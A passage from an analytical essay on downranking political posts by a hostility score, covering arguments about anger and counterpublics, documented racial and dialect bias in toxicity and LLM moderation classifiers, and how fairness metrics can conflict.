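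The premise is only that anger *can* be fitting, which seems right, but the objection needs more than that. A person may be entitled to feel angry without being entitled to an audience, and a platform could reply that everyone is free to be angry as long as they write calmly. Srinivasan considers a similar reply and answers that for many people, depending on their upbringing, a raised voice is part of being angry. Anger is also a call for others to share one's view of a wrong, and downranking means fewer people hear it. The point about raised voices is weaker for writing, since an author can usually revise a post before publishing it. Still, revising takes effort, and people with more to be angry about have to do more of it. Srinivasan doesn't claim that angry rhetoric is always justified, and her defence of anger doesn't extend to violence, so it gives no reason to drop support for partisan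 violence from the score.

The second premise nearly follows from the definition, because apt anger requires a real wrong. But people who have been wronged do not necessarily write more angry posts. Those stereotyped as aggressive face worse consequences for showing anger and may hold back, while people who have suffered no injustice write plenty of furious posts. Nobody has yet shown which groups' posts a hostility score pushes down most. Piccardi and colleagues broke down the share of flagged posts by the reader's party but did not report who wrote them.

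The objection would remain even if the numbers were equal across groups. Suppose a tenth of the posts from each of two groups are angry, but nearly all the anger is justified in one group and unfounded in the other. A penalty on tone would push down the same share of each group's posts, but one group would lose far more justified complaints. To account for this, a platform would have to decide which complaints are justified, and supporters of both American parties believe the other side has wronged them.

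The third premise holds for the PolitiFeed codebook as written, because emotion alone adds six points. Whether losing those places in the feed is a harm depends on the baseline. If engagement ranking gives angry posts an unearned advantage, downranking might only remove it. Piccardi and colleagues found some support for this, since users engaged more with political posts than with others. But the flagged posts drew no more engagement than moderate political posts, so downranking them does more than cancel an advantage over other political posts.

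The conclusion is therefore plausible but unproven. It depends on how much fitting anger people post and how heavily a given score weighs tone.

### One public or several

Someone could accept all this and still think that a shared forum needs a standard of conduct, and that calm argument is the obvious choice. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this idea its best-known form in his 1962 history of the public sphere, his term for a space separate from both the state and the market where citizens discuss their common affairs. In the ideal version, anyone may join, and participants set aside private interests and differences of rank to argue as equals. Their discussion produces public opinion in a strong sense, a consensus about the common good. Habermas acknowledged that real public spheres never met this ideal, above all because they were not open to everyone as they claimed.

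Fraser (1990), in *Rethinking the Public Sphere*, regards the concept of the public sphere as indispensable but thinks that formally admitting everyone is not enough. Drawing on historians of Europe and the United States, she argues that the rules of style and decorum in public forums were marks of status that kept women and poorer men from taking part as equals. Such obstacles can persist after the law admits everyone. Her modern example is the faculty meeting, where men interrupt women more often than women interrupt men and take longer turns. She argues that when unequal people talk as if they were equal, this usually helps those who already have the advantage. She also thinks that no forum can be culturally neutral, since each suits some ways of speaking better than others.

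Fraser concludes that an unequal society needs more than one public. Members of subordinated groups need counterpublics, spaces where they can talk among themselves and work out their own views and demands. Her main example is the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookstores, conferences and festivals. Women in the movement coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape", and could then argue about these things in public. Fraser thinks a counterpublic is valuable because it combines a place to withdraw and regroup with a training ground for addressing everyone else.

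A hostility score could interfere with both functions. Members of a group comparing experiences of police violence may write many posts like the warning, for readers who know the context. If an algorithm ranks these posts low, members may not find each other's accounts and may never form a demand to put to outsiders. When they do address outsiders, they may have to show less emotion to be heard, because the codebook counts it against them.

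But Fraser's argument doesn't rule out standards of conduct in a shared feed. She expects even an equal society to need a wider arena where people from different publics discuss policies that affect them all, and she leaves open the empirical question of whether they would share enough norms to agree. She also warns that some counterpublics are anti-democratic, and that well-meaning ones can exclude people too. Exempting every counterpublic from a score for anti-democratic content would therefore defeat the score's purpose.

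Existing engagement-based feeds also have mixed effects on counterpublics. Bernstein and colleagues note that these feeds can help counterpublics form by connecting like-minded people who might never have met. The feeds can also expose counterpublics to harassment, because they make it easier for motivated harassers to become visible. So a societal objective might protect a counterpublic from attackers while making its members harder to find. Which effect is larger probably varies by community, and nobody seems to have measured it.

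Marxist-feminist critics of content moderation want to replace the standard altogether. They argue that platforms treat white, middle-class politeness as the mark of a healthy conversation, so their systems push down angry activists while politely worded bigotry gets through. They propose three changes. Moderation should replace civility as its goal with participatory parity, Fraser's term for people being able to take part as peers. It should consider who is speaking to whom, so that an insult from a migrant-rights activist to a powerful politician doesn't count the same as that politician's insult to migrants. And its designers should weigh mistakes by their consequences, whereas an accuracy statistic counts every error equally. The day before a planned protest, for example, Facebook took down a page that Egyptian activists were using to organize, and restored it about six hours later.

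The complaint about polite bigotry applies to the PolitiFeed codebook. A hypothetical post that reads "It would be better if people like them did not teach our children" contains no insult and no obvious emotion, and it would total about 10 to 12 under the written rules. An angry reply from one of the teachers could easily score 15.

The proposed remedy has problems, several of which its supporters acknowledge. To consider who is speaking, a platform must either guess users' identities, sometimes wrongly, or ask users to declare them. Impostors could claim a protected identity, and an authoritarian government could use the records to find its critics. The proposal also lacks a formula or a test. Parity is no more neutral than civility, because someone who believes that the same rules of conduct should apply to everyone, whatever their position in society, would see parity as another community's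 value built into the system.

### How far the defence of the score succeeds

Defenders of the score can answer that it doesn't belong to any one community. Piccardi and colleagues describe the eight attitudes as "bipartisan threats" to a healthy democracy, and the rules apply equally to both parties. The insult's total stays at 18 if "Republicans" replaces "Democrats." This answer is convincing for some of the attitudes, because most people in either party can see why a democracy suffers when citizens support political violence or reject election results they dislike.

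It works less well for the others. A rule can treat the two parties alike and still treat communities within them differently, and the protest and the warning don't mention a party. Bipartisanship is also a contested value. Someone who regards the right to vote as non-negotiable may oppose a compromise over it, and would not accept that this makes them a threat to democracy.

A second defence is that the field experiment on X moved a post only if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes. Anger is not one of the eight, so a post that was merely angry should have stayed where it was. The protest and the warning might well have stayed too, since neither clearly expresses four of the attitudes. The threshold is a real improvement on a total to which emotion can add six points.

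But the threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. Piccardi and colleagues found that partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tend to occur together. Those four are enough to meet the threshold, so a post could qualify without any support for violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates. Nearly a third of the political posts in participants' feeds qualified, which suggests that the threshold caught much more than extreme material.

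The same experiment hints at how to narrow the score. In an exploratory analysis, participants ended up colder toward the other party when more of the posts in their feeds expressed partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship or biased evaluation of facts. Social distrust, which the warning triggers most directly, was not among the three. A designer might be able to drop it from the score and lose little of the benefit. The analysis can't establish this because posts that express one attitude often express others, but a new experiment could.

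Some defenders of the score would reply to the argument from fitting anger that members of marginalized groups also receive hostility, and that those who receive the most may gain the most from a calmer feed. This is plausible, and it is a good reason not to assume that the groups with most cause for anger would want the score abolished. But the codebook targets hostility between parties. An angry slur against a minority would still score fairly high, because name-calling and emotion count under several variables, while the calm post about teachers would mostly get through. The score would therefore do more to limit angry abuse than calmly expressed exclusion, and a group's benefit would depend on which it faces more.

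Finally, a platform can rank by more than one value. Jia and colleagues recommend balancing several so that a feed doesn't suppress justified anger and protest. Suppose the insult and the protest both have an engagement score of 10 and a hostility score of 18, and that λ is 0.2. Each then scores 10 − 0.2 × 18 = 6.4. Now add a second value, "draws attention to unfair treatment", with a weight of 0.3. If the protest scores 8 on it and the insult 0, the protest rises to 6.4 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.8 and the insult stays at 6.4.

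So balancing can separate posts that a single score treats alike. But it also requires a codebook for unfair treatment, and people who support the voting law are unlikely to agree that the protest deserves an 8. They and the law's opponents would then disagree about what counts as unjust instead of what counts as hostile. Bernstein and colleagues recommend modelling the values that conflict, and they ask when a feed should push down speech that increases partisan animosity and when it should amplify it. They expect the answer to need both automated signals and some procedure for deciding, but they specify neither.

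## Whose posts are pushed down by mistake

The protest and the warning can both score high when a model applies the codebook exactly as written. A model can also make mistakes, such as scoring a friendly greeting as an insult, and these may harm some communities more than others. Nobody seems to have measured this for a partisan hostility score. The closest evidence concerns toxicity and hate speech classifiers, which sort posts into categories such as "offensive" and "harmless". Platforms have mostly used them to find posts to remove.

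### Raters from outside the community

Developers usually train a classifier on posts labelled by paid raters, so it reproduces the raters' idea of what is offensive. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) tested how much the choice of raters matters, using 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten workers had rated each comment for toxicity, and men outnumbered women among the workers by almost two to one. The researchers trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested all 30 on comments not used in training.

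Classifiers trained only on men's or only on women's ratings found 46 to 47 percent of the comments that men considered toxic, but only 42 to 43 percent of those that women considered toxic. Training on women's ratings barely narrowed this gap. This may be because the women agreed with each other less than the men did, which makes their judgements harder to predict.

In Binns and colleagues' study, the classifiers missed slightly more of what women found toxic than of what men did, but passed harmless comments at about the same rate for both. These figures suggest more false negatives by women's standards, though the researchers describe the result as more false positives. A site that used these classifiers would protect women slightly less than men, without removing more of the comments women find acceptable. The researchers chose gender mainly because the data made it easy to study.

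Combining several raters' votes into one label can also hide disagreement between communities. A model that always matches the majority's label looks nearly perfect if the measure ignores the raters in the minority. Stanford HAI reports that conventional toxicity models score .95 on a common measure where .5 means guessing, but at most .73 once researchers account for disagreement among raters.

### A dialect that looks like abuse

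The best-documented errors involve African American English, a dialect used by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people. Perspective, a toxicity scoring service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand the two remarks as equally harmless.

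Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), who use this example in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, looked for the same problem in two widely used sets of tweets labeled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. The researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, trained a classifier on each set, and counted each classifier's false positives.

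| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Overall accuracy did not reveal this. The first classifier correctly labeled 94 percent of the tweets in African American English and 88 percent of the others, so it seemed to serve speakers of the dialect better. Its accuracy on the dialect was high because the raters had called the great majority of those tweets offensive. The classifier misjudged nearly half of the dialect tweets that the raters had not called offensive, but under 6 percent of all tweets in the dialect, so the tweets not called offensive can have made up at most an eighth of that total.

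Sap and colleagues then ran the classifiers on other tweets. The classifiers labeled tweets in African American English offensive or abusive more than twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Among users who had reported their own race, tweets by Black users were 1.5 times as likely to be labeled offensive. These comparisons assume that tweets in different dialects are equally toxic on average, which the researchers acknowledge they did not test.

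Part of the problem lies in the labels. Sap and colleagues asked new raters about 1,351 tweets and told some of them the likely dialect or race of the author. Raters without that information judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5 percent of their ratings. The share fell to 33.1 percent when raters knew the dialect and to 30.1 percent when they also thought about the author's race. If the original labels were too harsh in the same way, the actual false positive rates are even higher than those in the table, because the test counted a classifier as correct whenever it repeated a rater's mistake.

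Even if every label is right, a classifier may still link the dialect to abuse, according to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020). The way researchers gather tweets can create such a link. The smaller set began with a Twitter search for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Such a search leaves out most ordinary conversation, so a classifier trained on the results gets few examples of the dialect in harmless use.

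In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets. Every classifier labeled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English.

### Reclaimed slurs and repeated insults

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the group it targets now use for themselves, often with affection or pride. A classifier that has seen the word mainly in attacks tends to score both uses alike. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a toxicity scoring service on tweets by prominent American drag queens. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a significant number of the queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.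 Dias Oliva and colleagues explain that trading mock insults with each other helps drag queens cope with hostility from outsiders.

HateCheck, a test suite also from 2021, isolates the problem by using the same word in hateful and harmless sentences. Four models, two of them commercial, correctly classified only about 18 to 40 percent of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. Their training data probably contained plenty of friendly swearing and very little friendly use of slurs.

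People who describe abuse face a related difficulty, because they often have to repeat what the abuser said. In a study of real posts from a neighbourhood-based platform, five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Other users disproportionately flagged these posts too.

In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed thought worse of the community and of their own place in it. The researchers also tested rewording the guidelines that tell users what to flag, which reduced the silencing among people across the political spectrum. This remedy is easy to implement, but it addresses the people who flag posts and leaves the classifiers unchanged.

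Some users avoid the problem by staying quiet, and a count of wrongly flagged posts doesn't include what they decided not to write. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) describes Black users who keep their experiences of racism private for fear of harassment or disbelief, and notes that moderation seems to stifle these conversations further. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) reports that people called the risk of losing a post or an account this way "Facebooking while Black".

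### What different groups lose

A group's high removal rate can reflect posts that broke the rules as well as classifier mistakes. In a 2021 survey of American social media users, Oliver Haimson and colleagues found that conservative, transgender and Black participants reported more removals than others, but of different kinds of posts. Conservatives had often lost posts that platforms' rules prohibited, such as misinformation or hate speech. Transgender participants had lost posts about transgender or queer issues, criticism of dominant groups, and posts that platforms treated as adult content even though the posts followed the rules. Black participants had mostly lost posts about racism and racial justice.

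Haimson and colleagues conclude that many of the conservatives' removals were correct under the rules, while many of the other groups' removals were mistakes or fell into grey areas. A conservative might object that the rules on misinformation were slanted, and the survey can't settle that. It also relies on what people remembered and chose to report. Still, it shows why a platform that equalized removal rates across these groups could leave most of its mistakes in place.

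### Tests of newer language models

Developers increasingly write moderation policies in plain language and have a language model apply them, much as GPT-4 applied the PolitiFeed codebook. A language model can use the context around a word, so it might avoid many of the mistakes older systems made.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: one against Black people, one against gay men and one against women. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed, and about 59 percent of the uses were. Chance and Chang compared four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with four systems built for moderation.

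The systems' agreement with the community's majority view ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all slurs, where 0 means chance. On the slur against Black people, nearly every system scored below zero. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59 percent of the time, and only two systems did better, both after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. Perspective, which is now being retired, did worse than most of the newer systems, so there has been some progress from a low starting point.

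Two features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. The community's raters were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group. A platform often doesn't know this, and the same sentence from an outsider could be an insult. One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but its developers built it to check conversations with chatbots. The general-purpose models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

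Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others worse. It changed the models' explanations more reliably than their decisions, because they repeated the definitions' wording whichever answer they gave. The most improved system, Google's ShieldGemma, became more lenient toward slurs in general. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the policy fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for insults. In a feed, reclaimed uses would therefore gain only 0.07 relative to insults, and both would rise relative to other posts. Better wording may have persuaded people on the neighbourhood platform, but it does not reliably correct a model.

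Sabadin and colleagues ran a broader test in eleven languages. They measured how often five open systems flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a hateful remark to condemn it, and how often the systems missed hateful sentences without slurs or swearing. The table shows results in four of the languages for three of the systems, all language models built to detect unsafe content. The Hindi test sentences were in Latin letters, which many people use to write Hindi online.

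| Language | Harmless flagged: small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard | Hate missed: small Qwen3Guard | Large Qwen3Guard | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | 26% | 61% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Spanish | 49% | 31% | 64% | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| Arabic | 43% | 29% | 69% | 50% | 63% | 16% |
| Hindi | 23% | 20% | 57% | 72% | 77% | 40% |

All three systems flag harmless speech least often in Hindi, but that is because they recognize little of anything in romanized Hindi, including hate speech. PolyGuard flags more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and it misses more hate speech in Arabic than in any other language except Hindi.

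The larger Qwen3Guard improved on the smaller one mainly in languages where the smaller one already did fairly well. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a system scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. Averaged over nine languages, the rate rose from 65 percent for the smaller model to 81 percent for the larger. In Arabic it rose only from 55 to 59 percent, and in Hindi it stayed at 54. Unclear sentences don't explain the low rates, because native speakers could distinguish the hateful sentences from the harmless ones well in both languages.

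The sentences came from a test suite rather than real feeds, and developers did not design these systems to moderate social media. The three researchers work for or advise a company that sells an alternative approach to detecting harm. They published their code and tested none of the company's products, so their figures are easier to trust than the broader argument they draw from them.

Progress since 2019 looks uneven. The four models in the original HateCheck test wrongly flagged roughly 60 to 82 percent of sentences with reclaimed slurs, while the small Qwen3Guard flagged 52 percent. The small Qwen3Guard also flagged about two thirds of replies that condemned hate speech, so people who repeat an insult to object to it still risk being flagged. Neither 2026 test measured African American English as a dialect, so the large gap Sap and colleagues found could have narrowed or stayed the same.

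### When the classifier is accurate

Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) argue in *Algorithmic content moderation* that serious problems would remain even if developers eliminated all these errors. They accept that large platforms need automation and that it can remove illegal material faster. But they object that a more accurate system enforces a rule better without making the rule any fairer.

Even a perfectly accurate classifier has to apply some definition of offence, and any definition will affect some groups more than others. Facebook once wrote its hate speech rules to treat all racial categories equally, but left some "sub-categories", such as Black children, unprotected. A more accurate classifier would only have enforced those rules more quickly and in more places.

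Gorwa and colleagues also argue that automation makes decisions harder to examine. Users who lose a post often can't tell whether software was involved or what criteria it applied, and platforms have kept their databases of prohibited material closed even to researchers they had vetted.

The third part of the argument is that automation makes political decisions look technical. Facebook reported that it removed 99.6 percent of terrorist propaganda before anyone complained, but it counted only material related to ISIS and al-Qaeda. Which other groups count as terrorists is a political question, and the high percentage draws attention away from it. Gorwa and colleagues compare this with spam filters, which work so well that few people still ask who decides what spam is. If software removed unpleasant speech as smoothly, people might also stop arguing about the rules for speech.

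The point about definitions also applies to human moderators, since a moderator with a rulebook enforces somebody's definition of offence too. The arguments about secrecy and politics are more specific to automation, and a societal objective function can partly address them. Jia and colleagues published their prompts, so anyone can see that emotion raises a post's score and object to that. But readers can't tell from a prompt how the model applies it or how large λ is. Presenting the value as a social science measure could also make a platform's choice to penalize it look like a scientific finding.

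### Whether people would do better

Human moderators also make uneven mistakes. The raters in Sap and colleagues' experiment were people, and so were the users who flagged their neighbours' accounts of racism. On Nextdoor, a neighbourhood platform, a user in Oakland criticized her neighbours' reaction to protests, and volunteer moderators flagged her comment under a civility rule. "People of color get their comments reported on quite a bit," she told BuzzFeed News. One person's experience proves little, but *Power Echoes* (2026), which examines moderation of conflicts between users of unequal status, also cites earlier findings that human moderation is not always neutral.

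Defenders of automation can add that a model is easier to check than a workforce. An auditor can give a model thousands of sentences, each in two dialects, and repeat the test after every change to the model. People get tired, differ from one another, and may behave better when they guess the purpose of the test. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that their own raters may have called fewer tweets offensive to avoid seeming prejudiced.

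This is a good argument for auditing models, but only if someone outside the company can run the audit and has labels from people who know how the community talks. The company must also be able to fix what the auditor finds, and Chance and Chang could not adjust LlamaGuard 3 or WildGuard through the prompt at all. A model's mistakes are also more uniform than those of human moderators. If one moderator misreads a dialect, a colleague may read the next post correctly, but a model with the same fault applies it to every post on the platform.

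### From removal to downranking

Most of this evidence concerns the removal of posts. Gorwa and colleagues also focus on removal, though they list downranking as a softer use of the same tools. The same causes of error should affect a hostility score, because the PolitiFeed codebook also counts name-calling and emotion. But the errors may differ in size, since a model that misreads a greeting as toxic won't necessarily read it as hostile to a political party.

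Downranking can also push down harmless posts because of small scoring errors that wouldn't get them removed. Suppose a model gives one community's harmless posts a violation score of 12 and another's a score of 8. A platform that removes posts scoring 18 or more would leave both up. But if it instead subtracts half the violation score from the engagement score (λ = 0.5), the first community's posts lose 6 points and the second's lose 4. A post from the first community with an engagement score of 10 then ends up at 4, below a less engaging post from the second community that drops from 9 to 5.

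Unlike a post that is wrongly removed, one that is wrongly downranked can still reach some readers. Downranking therefore tends to spread smaller losses over more posts. This difference disappears if the penalty is large enough. In the field experiment on X, some posts dropped by 150 places, and few people would scroll far enough to see them.

A removed post disappears from its author's page, and the platform often sends a notice. When a post is instead ranked lower in the feed, the author sees only that fewer people replied, which could also mean that the post was dull. *Social media as a formative educational and cultural environment* describes both removal and shadowbanning (quietly limiting a user's reach) as rarely transparent to the young people they affect. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain when they demote a post for breaking the law or their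 terms, and to let the author complain. But a post that scores badly on a societal objective breaks no rule, so this duty probably would not apply. It is also unclear what a successful appeal would restore, since a post has no correct place in the feed.

This secrecy has mixed effects. Black Americans in the follow-up experiment thought worse of a community after seeing it suppress an account of racism, and fewer people would notice if the post had only dropped in the feed. But Haimson and colleagues could survey people about removals because those people knew they had lost posts. A similar survey would miss most downranking because users rarely notice it. Outside researchers can test a scoring model on sample posts, but usually only the platform has the records needed to calculate how much reach each community lost.

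## What fairness metrics measure, and how equal numbers can leave unequal burdens

A platform with complete records of the reach each community lost would still have to choose how to compare those losses. Researchers have defined dozens of fairness metrics for comparing groups, mostly for decisions such as lending and hiring. Two communities can be equal on one metric and far apart on another.

### Five ways to compare two communities

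Suppose that downranking is a yes-or-no decision, as in the field experiment on X, where the system either flagged a post and pushed it down or left it alone. Most metrics then use one of these rates:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of posts with the trait that the system pushes down.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless posts that it pushes down.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of pushed-down posts that really have the trait.

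The table defines five common metrics for communities A and B. P stands for probability.

| Metric | What must be equal | Meaning in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(pushed down, given A) = P(pushed down, given B) | Each community has the same share of its posts pushed down |
| Equal opportunity | P(kept, given harmless and A) = P(kept, given harmless and B) | Harmless posts are equally likely to keep their place, so FPR is equal |
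| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR are both equal in A and B | The system catches hostile posts and spares harmless ones equally well |
| Predictive parity | PPV is equal in A and B | A pushed-down post is equally likely to deserve it |
| Fairness of exposure | exposure of A ÷ merit of A = exposure of B ÷ merit of B | Each community gets visibility in proportion to the merit of its posts |

Equal opportunity requires different things for authors and readers. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as an equal chance of a desirable outcome for everyone who qualifies. For the author of a harmless post, the desirable outcome is that the post keeps its place, which gives the version in the table. A reader who receives abuse wants the system to catch it, so the same principle would require an equal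 TPR for abuse aimed at each community.

Demographic parity is easy to calculate because it doesn't require judging which posts have the trait. But a platform could satisfy it by choosing one community's posts at random, as long as it pushed down the right share. TPR, FPR and PPV depend on raters' labels, so they are affected by the raters' errors, such as mistaking a dialect for abuse.

Fairness of exposure accounts for each post's position in a feed. Readers see the top more than the bottom, so researchers give each position a weight, for example 1/log₂(k + 1) for position k. The first four positions have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43. If A's two posts come first and B's two posts follow, A's average exposure is 0.82 and B's is 0.47. In the order A, B, B, A, the averages are 0.72 and 0.57.

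Exposure can reveal small penalties that the other four metrics miss. If scoring errors lower one community's harmless posts by a few places in the ranking but never push them over the cut-off for flagging, the community's false positive rate stays at zero even though those posts get less exposure.

But measuring exposure fairness also requires a definition of merit. If merit means predicted engagement, a community that loses places because of scoring errors will show a shortfall. The shortfall disappears if merit means the platform's final score, because that score already reflects the penalty, including its errors.

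A metric that combines several rates can also hide a gap. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the average odds difference among the most widely adopted metrics. It averages the gaps in TPR and FPR, then takes the absolute value. Suppose a system catches 90 percent of A's hostile posts and 80 percent of B's, but pushes down 5 percent of A's harmless posts and 15 percent of B's. The gaps are +10 and −10 points, so the metric is zero, although B's harmless posts are three times as likely to be pushed down.

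### Why the metrics conflict

A platform can't always satisfy every metric at once. Suppose 10 percent of A's posts and 30 percent of B's have the trait. Suppose also that in each community, the system catches 80 percent of those posts, and 80 percent of the posts it pushes down have the trait.

| Out of 1,000 posts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with the trait | 100 | 300 |
| Posts with the trait pushed down | 80 | 240 |
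| All posts pushed down | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless posts pushed down | 20 | 60 |
| All harmless posts | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

The general formula, where p is the base rate, is

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The system correctly pushes down a share p × TPR of all posts. For each of these, it also pushes down (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless posts, which here is one for every four harmful ones. The product of these two quantities, divided by the share of posts that are harmless, 1 − p, is the FPR. If TPR and PPV are the same in both communities, only p/(1 − p) can vary, so the false positive rates must differ if the base rates do.

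The platform could instead equalize the error rates, for example with a TPR of 80 percent and an FPR of 5 percent in both communities. It would then push down 80 hostile and 45 harmless posts from A, and 240 hostile and 35 harmless posts from B. Of the posts pushed down, 36 percent of A's would be harmless, compared with 13 percent of B's. Neither arrangement satisfies demographic parity, and the community that looks wronged changes from B under the first to A under the second.

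The conflict between equal error rates and equal PPV disappears if the base rates are the same, if the system makes no mistakes, or, trivially, if it catches nothing. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) also cite a 2024 finding by Somerstep and colleagues that decisions can change the population in ways that make incompatible metrics compatible. For instance, authors who learn what the ranking rewards might change a community's base rate, though they might just learn to phrase hostility politely.

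The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found a false positive rate nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. But COMPAS satisfied calibration, a measure related to predictive parity, which requires defendants with the same risk score to have the same chance of reoffending whatever their group. Both findings can be correct, and the disagreement is over which matters more.

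The result means that somebody has to choose between kinds of fairness, not that fairness is impossible. For downranking, equal false positive rates seem the more natural choice from an author's point of view, because someone whose harmless post was pushed down has little interest in how many of the other downranked posts were hostile. We can't tell from the field experiment on X whether its system met that standard. The system flagged a somewhat larger share of political posts in Republicans' feeds than in Democrats', but that gap could come from different base rates, mistakes or both.

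### Nine posts and thirty-six

If base rates are equal, a system can satisfy every flag-based metric and still burden one community more. Suppose communities A and B each write 1,000 posts, but A mostly discusses football while B is campaigning against a voting law. The system scores only the political posts.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Political posts | 100 | 400 |
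| Political posts with the trait | 10 | 40 |
| Of these, pushed down | 8 | 32 |
| Harmless political posts | 90 | 360 |
| Of these, pushed down by mistake | 9 | 36 |

An auditor who examines the political posts will find the same rates in both communities. The system pushes down 17 percent of the posts, catches 80 percent of the hostile ones, wrongly pushes down 10 percent of the harmless ones, and has a PPV of 47 percent. Yet it pushes down 36 harmless posts in B, compared with nine in A.

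When all posts are counted, the system pushes down 1.7 percent of A's posts and 6.8 percent of B's, so demographic parity fails. The false positive rate over all harmless posts is 0.9 percent for A and 3.8 percent for B. Whether the system looks fair therefore depends on which posts are in the denominator.

Political posts are the right denominator for testing whether the model treats similar posts alike, and all posts are the right one for measuring how much of a community's conversation the ranking suppresses. A third option is to divide by the number of members. If B has 200 members and A has 50, each community loses 0.18 harmless posts per member, and the burden looks equal again.

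A defender of the system could say that B's members chose to write about politics. Someone who drives four times as far as a neighbour can expect four times as many accidents, but that doesn't make the roads unfair. This defence works for people who argue about politics as a hobby, but it is less convincing if B's members are writing about a law that closed their own polling places.

To equalize the number of mistakes, the platform would have to cut B's false positive rate on political posts from 10 to 2.5 percent, which would bring B's 36 mistakes down to nine. With the same model, it could do this only by setting a higher cut-off for B, which would let more of B's hostile posts through and treat identical posts differently depending on who wrote them. A better model could reduce B's mistakes without these drawbacks, but it would probably need more labelled examples of how B's members write.

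Error rates are harder to estimate for small communities. Nine mistakes among 90 harmless posts give a measured rate of 10 percent, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 16 percent. Two communities with "equal" measured rates could therefore have very different true rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) recommends replacing comparisons between single numbers with statistical tests that account for group size. For very small groups, such a test may show only that there is too little data to tell whether the rates differ.

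### When meeting a metric does harm

A fairness intervention that equalizes decisions can still hurt people through what happens next. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this with a model of bank lending. A borrower who repays a loan gains credit score, and one who defaults loses it. The average change in a group's score is

Σ (share of the group at score x) × (chance of a loan at x) × (expected change from a loan at x)

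Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with a 90 percent chance of repaying gains 35 points on average, while one with a 50 percent chance loses 25. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 percent chance and the rest have a 50 percent chance. A bank that cares only about profit lends to the 20, and the group's average score rises by 7 points. Now suppose a rule requires equal lending rates across groups, and the bank already lends to 60 percent of a much larger group. To match that rate, it lends to 40 more people in the disadvantaged group, each with a 50 percent chance of repaying. The disadvantaged group's average score then falls by 3 points instead of rising by 7, so the rule harms the group it was meant to help.

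These numbers are invented, but Liu and colleagues proved that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. In some settings, only equal selection rates, of the two, cause decline. Under a mild assumption, a bank that only maximizes profit never causes decline, because the risk of default stops it from lending before loans start to hurt borrowers on average. The researchers' experiments with 2003 credit score data were consistent with the theory.

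The result shows that fairness rules can do harm, but not that they commonly do. In the model, being refused a loan doesn't affect an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules do harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how reliably the disadvantaged group repays, and such underestimates are often why people want these rules.

Something similar could happen in a feed. To equalize two communities' reach, a platform might show one community's posts to readers who are less and less interested in them, and some of those readers might respond with abuse. This is speculation, but it would be a good reason to measure the replies authors get as well as their reach.

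Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer policy turns out better for everybody once it has changed the population. They compared a Rawlsian version of fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which minimizes the burden on the worst-off group, with an egalitarian version, which minimizes the gap between groups. In their model, the Rawlsian version never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Giving it enough weight reduces overall costs whenever borderline applicants from the disadvantaged group later cost the bank less if it lends to them than if it refuses them. The egalitarian version can reduce lending to the advantaged group, so overall costs fall only if the bank's gain from one group also outweighs its loss from the other.

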